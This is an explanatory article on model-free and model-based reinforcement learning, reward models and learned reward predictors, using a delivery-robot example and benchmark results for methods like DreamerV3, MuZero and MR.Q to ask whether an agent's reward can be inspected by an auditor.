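# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning, and whether a learned reward can be inspected

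## What do "model-free", "model-based" and "reward" mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts, such as a robot controller, game player or chatbot) learns from a numerical reward. The agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, without being shown the right ones. Model-free methods learn what to do without learning how the world responds to actions or what earns reward. Model-based methods learn those two things, or get them from a designer, and use them to work out what to do.

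Researchers have long argued over which family performs better, but the division also matters to anyone who has to check a trained agent. If some part of the system represents the reward separately from the behaviour, an auditor can give that part invented situations and see how it scores them. If the system has only a rule for acting, the auditor has to reason backwards from the agent's actions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) expressed this hope in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind: "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for." Whether that is right depends partly on what "reward" means, because researchers use the word for several different things.

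### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines a Markov decision process as a set of states, a set of actions, and two functions: a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

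For example, a delivery robot at a junction, S, can go left to bay L or right to bay R. It unloads in the bay it reaches, which ends the episode. Unloading earns 10 at L and 8 at R, and moving earns 0. Left always leads to L and right always leads to R, so every transition probability is 1 or 0.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. "At S, go left" is a policy; in modern systems the rule is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

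G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, going left returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right returns 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

Discounting keeps the return finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching the reward sooner (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*). Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 would suit a robot with a one-in-ten chance of being shut down after every move. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the robot at S, whose immediate reward is 0 either way, has no reason to prefer one bay to the other.

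The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. At S the Q-values are 9 for left and 7.2 for right. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each value to the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from wherever it leads. For "left", the immediate reward is 0, the only next state is L, and the only action at L is to unload for 10, so the Q-value is again 9. The probabilities matter when an action can lead to more than one state. If a wet floor sent the robot to R on one left turn in ten, the Q-value of left would fall to 0.9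 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8) = 8.82, which is still higher than the 7.2 for right.

### What the "model" contains

"Model-free" is a confusing name for a method that trains a neural network, because any neural network is a model in the loose sense. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore use "model" more narrowly, to mean the transition function and the reward function together. A model-free method learns a controller without learning a model, while a model-based method learns a model and derives the controller from it.

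For the junction, a model-free agent that learns Q-values ends training with two numbers, 9 and 7.2. It can act well by picking the larger, but it has no record that left leads to L, and neither number is a reward. A 9 could come from a reward of 10 one move away, or from an immediate reward of 9 with nothing to follow. A complete table would also hold entries of 10 and 8 for unloading in the two bays, which equal the rewards only because nothing comes afterwards.

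The model-based agent stores the map (left leads to L, right leads to R) and the rewards (0 for moving, 10 for unloading at L, 8 for unloading at R). It has to compute the values 9 and 7.2 when it needs them. Someone inspecting the agent could see that the reward for unloading is 2 higher at L than at R.

Papers draw the boundary between model-free and model-based methods in different places. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) calls a method model-based if the algorithm explicitly learns a transition and reward model. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland and colleagues, 2020) also accepts a model supplied by the designer, but requires the method to learn a policy or value function for the whole problem, so a planner that searches afresh at every step is a borderline case. In much practical work, "the model" means the transitions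 alone. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (Nagabandi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that trained a network to predict the next state, took the reward function as given, and chose actions by planning through the network's predictions. An auditor can read the reward in such a system if a person wrote it down, regardless of what the network learned.

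### Three things called "reward"

The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step during training. A designer may write it as a few lines of code (10 for unloading at L, 8 at R), or it may be learned. It is part of the training set-up, and the agent need not contain a copy of it, since a model-free robot just receives the numbers.

A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI judgements to score behaviour. They then use it as the reward function, typically because nobody can write down exactly what they want, such as what makes a chatbot's answer helpful. Despite its name, it is not a world model, because it doesn't predict what happens next. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, whereas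 a reward model lets the designer control it but makes the implementation more complicated.

In a model-based agent, a reward predictor estimates the reward for a step the agent has only imagined. It is part of the world model, which consists of the learned transition model and whatever the designers attach to it. The predictor learns from rewards the agent has received, so it can be badly wrong about places the agent has seldom visited. A robot that had hardly ever unloaded at R might predict a reward of 12 there and set off to collect it.

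One system can contain all of these. Suppose warehouse staff judge the robot's deliveries, a reward model learns from their judgements, and a model-based agent trains on the reward model's scores. An auditor who inspects the agent's reward predictor then sees estimates of the reward model's scores, which are themselves estimates of the staff's judgements.

Value functions, which estimate the return still to come, are also easy to confuse with reward models. Lambert compares them with outcome reward models, which estimate at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether an answer will turn out correct. The two can have the same architecture and output one number per token, but the numbers mean different things and the training targets come from different sources. An outcome reward model learns from fixed labels, while a value function usually learns from the rewards the current policy receives,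 so its targets change whenever the policy does.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on pairwise comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes a procedure that trains two networks, a policy and a reward estimate, through three processes running in parallel. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more of the estimated reward. People compare pairs of short segments of that behaviour. Supervised learning fits the reward estimate to all the comparisons collected so far.

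The fitting step needs some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives. If two outcomes have equal scores, the predicted probability that a judge prefers either one is 0.5. If the model gives the robot's delivery to L a score of 10 and its delivery to R a score of 8, the predicted probability that a judge prefers L is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −ln P over the dataset. With those scores, a recorded choice of L adds 0.13 to the loss and a recorded choice of R adds 2.13.

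The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so 2 and 0 would fit the comparisons as well as 10 and 8. A single score from a reward model therefore means little without another to compare it with. If the staff preferred L in 88 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(88/12), again about 2. This gap measures how consistently they chose L, not how much they cared. If they chose L all 100 times because of some trivial advantage, fitting the formula would push the gap up without limit.

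We also can't tell from the gap who disagreed with whom. The 88 might come from a hundred people who all waver, or from 88 who always want L and 12 who always want R, and the fitted scores would be the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more general point that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, and that the resulting score depends on how the developers sampled the judges and which loss they minimised. A single score also cannot express circular preferences. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can represent all three preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a motive for replacing the single score with game-theoretic methods.

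### Why the two distinctions do not coincide

Model-free agents, like model-based ones, can have a readable reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, is usually model-free, but it has an explicit reward model that anyone with access can query. Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model and then train the language model against it, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. The second stage usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a variant of it, and Glanois and colleagues class PPO as model-free. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, there are no state transitions to model, because the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole answer counts as one action, and the episode ends there.

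The choice of algorithm is separate from the decision to learn a reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that any reinforcement learning algorithm can update the policy once there is a learned reward function, though the reward may keep shifting while it is still being trained. Preferences can also train something other than a reward. *RENEW* (2026) applies the same comparison method to the transition model, using human feedback to make an agent's predictions of the world more accurate.

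Five methods illustrate different ways of using models and rewards. Q-learning learns Q-values from experience. The second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, described above. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Dreamer learns a world model and trains its policy on steps simulated with it. The fifth method is a planner with a hand-written cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

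| | Separate reward representation: yes | Separate reward representation: no |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model: yes | Dreamer (learned reward predictor); planner with a hand-written cost | None of the five |
| Transition model: no | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (reward model) | Q-learning; direct preference optimisation |

Q-learning only requires reward numbers as they arrive, so it would run even if nobody had written down the rule that produces them. In practice, a program often produces those numbers, and an auditor who has the training code can read it. But that program is part of the training environment, and the agent could be shipped without it.

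The empty cell can be filled by combining a transition model with a learned value for each position. A transition model alone cannot rank left above right, because it has no information about which bay is better. For example, a board-game program can use the rules to find the position each legal move would produce, then pick the move that leads to the highest learned chance of winning. This program has transitions and values but no separate reward for the steps along the way, so it has only half a model under the strict definition, which requires both transitions and reward.

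A "yes" in the reward column means only that the reward exists as a separate object. Glanois and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person could work through its operation by hand. The robot's reward of 10 in one place and 8 in another easily meets that definition, but a reward model built on a large language model is far from meeting it. An auditor can still run test cases through the larger model and compare the scores, so it counts as an inspectable reward, meaning a reward representation that people can query, test or read separately from the policy. In practice, people inspect large learned rewards mostly by querying and testing them.

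## How do the two kinds of method learn and choose, and which performs better?

An auditor can query only the parts of an agent that still exist when training ends. Some of those parts choose the agent's actions, and others only helped to train it. Their roles depend on the algorithm and can't be determined from the label "model-free" or "model-based" alone. Model-based methods often learn from less experience but usually need more computation, and which kind performs better varies from one benchmark to the next.

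### Learning Q-values

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the Q-value of each action in each state, and corrects one estimate after every step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the update is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate, computed by applying the Bellman equation to the step just taken, and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

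Suppose the delivery robot starts with every estimate at 0, and α is 0.5. On its first trip left, moving earns 0 and the estimate for unloading at L is still 0, so the estimate for "left" stays at 0. Unloading then earns 10, which raises the unloading estimate to 5. On the second trip, the estimate for "left" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. It rises to 4.5 on the third trip and approaches its true value of 9 on later trips. The reward changes the estimate at the junction only after it has changed the estimate at the bay, so plain Q-learning can need a lot of experience when rewards come many steps after the actions that earned them.

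The robot also has to explore. If it happened to turn right on its first two trips, the Q-value for "right" would be 1.8 and the one for "left" would be 0. If it then always chose the action with the higher value, it would never discover the better bay on the left. Q-learning agents therefore take some actions at random during training. After training, the agent keeps only the Q-values, stored in a table or a neural network, and picks the action with the largest one.

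### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods change the policy itself. Say the robot goes left with probability 0.5. Its average return from the junction is then 8.1, halfway between 9 and 7.2, so a trip left returns 0.9 more than average and a trip right 0.9 less. Researchers call this difference the advantage, A. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely:

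θ ← θ + α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's parameters and π(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. If θ is a single number and the probability of going left is 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), one trip left with a learning rate of 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.45, which raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.61.

Large steps are risky because the altered policy also collects the next batch of data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, limits them. With ρ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

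min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops improving once the probability of left reaches 0.6, so the step to 0.61 would already go slightly too far. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the average return that the advantage is measured against. The critic has no role once training is over.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. This saves a lot of memory, since a language model's critic is often another network of similar size. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers to a maths question are right (score 1) and two are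 wrong (score 0), the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO then uses the advantages in a clipped update like PPO's.

### Learning with a model

*Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts model-based methods by how they use the model. Some use it to generate training experience, some to plan over sequences of actions, and some to guide a tree search.

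Dyna, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton around 1990, is the simplest way to generate experience. After each real step, the agent makes an ordinary Q-learning update, stores the step in its model, and then makes extra updates on steps drawn from the model. After one real trip to L, the robot's model records that left leads to L and that unloading there earns 10. Replaying these steps brings their Q-values close to 9 and 10 without any more driving. Replay doesn't help with bay R, because the model has no information about it until the robot goes there.

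Dreamer also learns from simulated steps, but it trains a policy on them. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each observation, a recurrent network summarises what came before, and further networks predict the next compressed state, the reward, and whether the episode continues. The policy acts inside this world model for 16 imagined steps, starting from states the agent visited. A critic estimates the return beyond that point, and the policy shifts towards actions that lead to higher returns than the critic predicted.

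DreamerV3 predicts rewards for 16 steps and relies on the critic to estimate the rewards after that. Its discount factor is 0.997, so if every step gave the same reward, about 95% of the discounted total would come after the sixteenth step. The critic also learns largely from imagined rollouts, so errors in the reward predictor can affect the policy both directly and through the critic's estimates.

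When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples from the policy without looking ahead. The encoder and the memory still run, because the policy takes their output as its input. The reward predictor does not need to run, so deleting it after training would not change the agent's behavior.

MuZero, from DeepMind, searches before every move. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes MuZero's model as predicting only what planning needs. One network turns the observation into a hidden state, a second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and a reward, and a third outputs a value and a set of promising moves. MuZero uses them to build a tree of possible futures. Each pass starts at the current state and works down the tree, favouring moves that have a high estimated value, that the third network rates as promising, or that have had few visits.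 When the pass reaches a move that is new to the tree, the second network predicts the resulting state and the third estimates its value. MuZero combines that estimate with the predicted rewards to update the average value of each move along the path.

In the original experiments, MuZero made 50 such passes per move in Atari games and 800 in board games, then chose among moves according to how often the search had visited them. Training also teaches the policy network to predict those visit counts, so later searches begin from better guesses.

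TD-MPC2, a method for continuous control such as moving a robot's joints, plans at decision time by sampling many short action sequences rather than searching a tree. Some of these sequences come from a learned policy. The planner runs each sequence through its model and scores it by adding the predicted rewards to an estimated value for the state where the sequence ends. It then samples again near the best sequences and repeats this a few times. It carries out only the first action and plans again at the next step.

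Dong and colleagues' method, QWM, adds lookahead to an otherwise model-free learner. The policy proposes several actions, a learned model predicts the state each would lead to, and the policy proposes more actions from those states. In the general version, an action's score is the average of the Q-function's direct estimate and a second estimate, the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the predicted states that follow. Their robot tasks give a reward only on completion, so they train no reward predictor, and the resulting agent has a transition model but no separate representation of reward.

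| Method | Main parts at the end of training | What picks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-values | The largest Q-value |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Policy |
| GRPO | Policy | Policy |
| Dyna (with Q-learning) | Q-values, transition and reward model | The largest Q-value |
| Dreamer | Policy, critic, world model with reward predictor | Policy, using the world model's encoder and memory |
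| MuZero | Policy, value network, world model with reward predictor | Tree search |
| TD-MPC2 | Policy, Q-function, world model with reward predictor | Planner over short action sequences |
| QWM | Policy, Q-function, transition model | Tree search scored by Q-values |

Only MuZero and TD-MPC2 use their reward predictors directly when choosing an action. Dreamer and Dyna use theirs during training, so a later edit to the reward predictor would not change the agent's choices until the agent was trained again.

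### Results on benchmarks

DreamerV3 has some of the best results for model-based learning. Hafner and colleagues ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, and it beat a carefully tuned PPO in all eight. On 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play, it outscored MuZero while using a fraction of the computation. On 30 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, it took 100 million frames to pass the scores that two model-free agents, IMPALA and R2D2+, reached with a billion. Neither of those agents was designed to learn from less data, however.

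The same paper reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a staged series of easier tasks. It found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. Hafner and colleagues simplified the game a little, with single actions for crafting items and faster block-breaking. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor (GPU), whereas VPT, an earlier agent that started from human play, used 720 GPUs for nine days.

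Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found less favourable results for DreamerV3. They tested their own model-free method, MR.Q, on 118 environments using the same settings throughout. MR.Q scored highest on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, both when learning from body-sensor readings and when learning from images. On a smaller set of locomotion tasks, it came slightly behind TD7, another model-free method. DreamerV3 scored highest on Atari, with a network 40 times larger than MR.Q's, but it did worse than the older model-free method TD3 at locomotion and did not learn the Control Suite's Dog and Humanoid tasks at all.

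This seems to conflict with the *Nature* results, in which DreamerV3 matched or beat the best methods on the same control suite. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Hafner and colleagues used 20 of the suite's tasks, while Fujimoto and colleagues used 28, adding tasks from the evaluation of TD-MPC2. Fujimoto and colleagues also allowed 10 million frames on Atari, compared with Hafner's 200 million. Changing the tasks in a benchmark can change the average score a lot, so I would not infer a general ranking of the two families from either paper.

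MR.Q is also imperfect evidence for model-free methods. It trains its internal features to predict the reward, the next state's features and the end of the episode, but it never uses these predictions to plan or simulate experience. Because it learns both transitions and reward, it would arguably count as model-based under the strict definition from Glanois and colleagues. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the predictive training, performance fell on all four benchmarks, including by 0.78 on Atari (where 1 is the gap between random and human play) and by 0.56 on locomotion (where 1 is TD3's level).

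They think this suggests that learning a model may help mainly by producing better features, with planning adding little on standard benchmarks. An experiment with DreamerV3 offers some support. Hafner and colleagues stopped parts of the training signal from shaping its features and found that its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations and much less on predicting rewards and values.

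QWM is evidence that lookahead can itself improve performance. Dong and colleagues built it on EXPO, an existing model-free learner, and compared the two on three simulated robot-arm tasks. QWM learned faster on all three, with the clearest gains on the harder ones, such as assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. It worked best when it searched during both data collection and testing. QWM also beat TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, which succeeded only at lifting an object within the training time reported. The comparison with EXPO is more informative because it changes the search while keeping the underlying learner the same.

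Model-based methods usually need more computation. Hafner and colleagues' PPO ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a typical setting, because it made fewer updates for each step of experience. TD-MPC2 took 1.3 days to train on sensor readings and 8 days on images. For tasks seen through a camera, QWM's model was a video generator with five billion parameters, which required so much computation that Dong and colleagues searched with it only while collecting data. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to collect experience. Taking ten times as many steps may be easy in a video game but impractical on a physical robot.

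A model-based agent can also learn without collecting any new experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no interaction with the game. The world model first learned to predict video, then the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the policy improved by reinforcement learning on play generated by the world model. Tested in the real game with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about 7 of 1,000. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and imitated the players made the pickaxe in 11%. VPT's imitation-only version, which used about 100 times as much data, did not regularly get further than making sticks.

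That test compared Dreamer 4 only with methods that learn by imitation, so it does not show how a model-free reinforcement learner would have done with the same recordings. But practising inside the model did help Dreamer 4, which reached more milestones, and reached them sooner, than the same network did before that practice.

### What theory predicts

Both kinds of method can extract the same information from the same data, which makes close results less surprising. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of fixed features. Repeating model-free updates until the weights settle gives the same weights as fitting a linear model of the reward and the next features, rolling it forward, and adding up the discounted rewards. A table of states and actions is a special case, with one feature for each entry.

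Both kinds of method must also choose which actions to try while learning. In the tabular setting, theorists have again found no lasting gap between them. Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji proved in 2020 that a model-free algorithm can, over a long enough run, learn as fast as any method can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. It also needs less memory. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, it stores 4,000 Q-values, while a model-based method may store as many as 4 million transition probabilities.

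The two kinds of method can need very different amounts of data when the transitions have a structure that the Q-values lack. For example, a warehouse might have 20 doors, each open or shut, where each door's next position depends only on its current one and on the robot's action. There are over a million combinations of positions, but 20 small tables describe how all of them change. The value of a combination may still depend on every door at once. Wen Sun and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for some problems of this kind, the data needed by a model-based method grows only polynomially with the length of the task, while the data needed by any model-free method grows exponentially. They define "model-free" narrowly, as covering learners that get information about a state only from the values their candidate Q-functions give it.

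Learning a model may not help when a correct one is already available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that when a problem is small enough to solve exactly from known transitions and rewards, the exact solution generally matches or beats methods that learn from samples.

### Exploiting the model's errors

An agent that optimises its behaviour inside a learned model will find behaviour whose value the model overestimates, a problem called model bias. Suppose ten routes are each worth 8, and the robot's model estimates their values with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest will be about 9.5. A stronger optimiser that compares more routes will find a larger error.

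Errors also build up over time. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 16-step rollout is free of mistakes about 85% of the time and a 100-step rollout about 37%. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, in the worst case for their linear setting, the error in a value can be as large as the one-step errors multiplied by 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For DreamerV3 this multiplier is 333, so a steady error of 0.1 in the predicted reward could grow to 33 in the value.

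An agent that keeps interacting with the world can partly correct its model's overestimates of reward. When it goes where the model predicted a high reward and receives less, it learns from the difference. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings without interacting with the world, so its designers penalised the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. They also trained the dynamics on an even sample of the recordings, rather than one rich in successes, to avoid a model that predicts success too often.

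QWM trains its policy and Q-function only on real steps, which keeps the model's mistakes out of the training targets, but those mistakes can still mislead the search. Dong and colleagues found that looking two steps ahead generally worked best, and that considering too many candidate actions could make performance worse. They think the extra candidates give the search more errors to pick from.

Model-free learners have a milder form of the same problem, because the rewards and next states in their updates really happened. The "max" in the Q-learning update tends to select actions whose values are overestimated by chance, so MR.Q, like TD3 before it, trains two value functions and uses the lower estimate.

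### Reusing a model for new tasks

A transition model should be easier to reuse than a policy, because the way the world responds to actions stays the same when the goal changes. For example, a gripper moves the same way whichever object it has to pick up. Dreamer 4's design follows this idea. The policy and the reward predictor receive a label for the current task, but the part that predicts video has no access to it, and the same dynamics model serves all 20 tasks.

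Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, prove a version of the planner's advantage for tasks that share their transitions but have different rewards. Each observed transition helps a planner with every task, whereas an expert's demonstration helps an imitator only with the task it shows. As a result, the planner's error on each task does not grow with the number of tasks, while an imitator's average error can. The result requires a way to evaluate the reward on a new task, and a planner that must learn every reward separately loses the advantage. Even when the planner can evaluate the reward, the imitator may need less data if there are only a few tasks.

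In their robot system, a vision-language model evaluates each plan using imagined video of it. The system outperformed imitation-trained policies on new object layouts and on combinations of familiar tasks. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover model-free reinforcement learning, so that comparison remains open. Agents like TD-MPC2 would also need more than a new reward predictor to adapt to a new reward, because their learned values still reflect the old one.

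### Why language-model training is mostly model-free

Published recipes for training language models by reinforcement learning mostly use PPO, GRPO or close relatives, without a learned transition model. Such a model would have little to learn, even if each token counts as a separate action, because the next state is the existing text plus the new token, which a program can compute exactly. The quality of the finished answer is uncertain, but a better transition model would not help predict it.

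Experience is also easy to get, because a developer can return to any prompt and generate as many answers as the hardware allows. The economics survey's term for this is "simulator omnipotence", meaning that researchers who control the source of their data run short of computation before samples. Model-based learning typically uses extra computation to reduce the experience it needs, which is a poor tradeoff when producing experience mostly takes computation anyway.

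A search like MuZero's would still be possible if the transitions were known exactly. DeepSeek's researchers tried tree search while developing their reasoning model R1, but reported in 2025 that they could not get it to scale. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers struggled to train a value network good enough to guide the search. GRPO avoids this difficulty by having the model complete several answers and comparing their scores.

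The case is weaker for language models that work as agents. The result of sending an email or changing a live database depends on other people and software, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. A learned model could reduce the number of risky trials there. For coding and many office tasks, though, developers can run the agent on a disposable copy of the real software, which provides correct transitions without a learned model.

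## Is the reward inside a model-based agent readable, and does it steer the agent?

Agents like Dreamer and MuZero contain a reward predictor, but an auditor can't read it like a line of code. Its input is a latent state, a vector of numbers that the agent's networks compute from its observations. Nobody assigns meanings to those numbers, so if the delivery robot's latent state has 500 entries, no single entry has to mean "at bay L".

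The auditor can still query the predictor by showing the encoder an image of the robot at L and reading the predicted reward. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, did something similar with DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3. Their agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm that earned reward for holding its tip on a target. They plotted the predicted reward for positions across the arm's range, and the maps showed which of two targets had the higher predicted reward. This works well for an arm moving in a plane, but a kitchen robot has too many possible situations to plot, so the auditor would have to guess which ones matter.

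Working out what one agent's latent states mean may not help with interpreting another's. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained several agents of each type and measured how well a linear formula could translate one agent's latent states into another's. On a scale where 100% is a perfect translation, TD-MPC2 scored 87.5% and DreamerV3 scored 43.4%.

### Models that only have to get the values right

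A model can support perfect planning while describing the world wrongly. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study how wrong it can be. Their starting point is the Bellman update for a policy π, which turns any function v of the state into a new one:

T_π v(s) = expected value of [r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)], with a chosen by π

A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if these updates are the same in both. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies. Proper value equivalence requires only that each policy in the set has the same value, from every state, in the model as in the environment. Many different models can meet this condition. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model meets it for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment.

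In one such model of the junction, the robot earns 9 for turning left or 7.2 for turning right, and the episode then ends. A robot that starts in a bay still earns 10 for unloading at L and 8 for unloading at R. The model gives every policy its true value from every state, so a planner using it would choose correctly. But an auditor who read the rewards would conclude that the robot earns its reward by turning left, and that unloading afterwards doesn't matter.

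MuZero's predicted rewards have less freedom than this, because training compares each one with the reward the agent received at that step. Its latent states are much less constrained, because they can leave out anything that planning doesn't need. If bumping into people never affected the reward during training, the latent state may not record whether anyone is in the corridor. The auditor could then give the encoder a corridor with a person and one without, and get the same predicted reward for both.

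### How accurate the predictions are

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For many sequences of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total the same actions earned in the real simulator. This directly tests the reward predictor as planning uses it, several imagined steps into the future.

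The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon approached the 5 or 10 steps the model was trained on, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues then had MuZero search without its value network or its policy network's suggestions about which actions to try. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and worked only partly in Cart Pole. Restoring the suggestions helped, apparently because they kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Planning with the model could improve the policy only to a limited extent, so He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the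 agent a richer representation of values and policies.

This is awkward for auditors, who often want to ask about things the agent rarely does, such as driving through a fire door.

Newer world models have a similar weakness. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, fed recorded actions to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a world model that learns without any reward. They then compared the latent states that each model predicted with those its encoder computed from what really happened. They used three simple control tasks and found that agents could earn high rewards while predicting badly. Schmidt and colleagues, who used the same measure on the same kinds of task, give these averages for agents that learned from images:

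| Method | Agreement one second ahead | Reward on Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668, 792, 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911, 744, 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5, 69, 171 |
| world2vec (better version) | 97.7% | 826, 895, 232 |

The test recordings came from random actions, which a trained agent rarely takes, so the first two models may be more accurate along their agents' usual paths. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for the model's errors. If so, an auditor who examined only the world model would miss information about the task that those networks hold.

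World2vec's predictions were far more accurate, but it still failed at CartPole. It has no reward predictor for an auditor to query. Instead, the user gives it images of the desired outcome, and it plans towards latent states close to those of the images. Anyone can read the objective by looking at the images, but the encoder determines which states count as close.

### Finding the game state inside a world model

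Translating latent states into facts such as "the ball is near the paddle" would help an auditor tell which situations the predictor rates highly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) looks for such facts in two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next frame's tokens with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, like many image generators.

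Zhang recorded the models' internal activations on 10,000 frames per game and fitted linear probes, which estimate a quantity such as the ball's position as a weighted sum of activations. Their accuracy is measured by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, the probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, but the R² for its vertical position was just under 0.6 in both. For ball position in Pong, the figures were 0.97 and 0.98. Probes on the raw pixels failed to locate the ball in Breakout, so the models had converted the image into a form that made the ball's position easier to estimate. The probes also recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but probes on the raw pixels did about as well.

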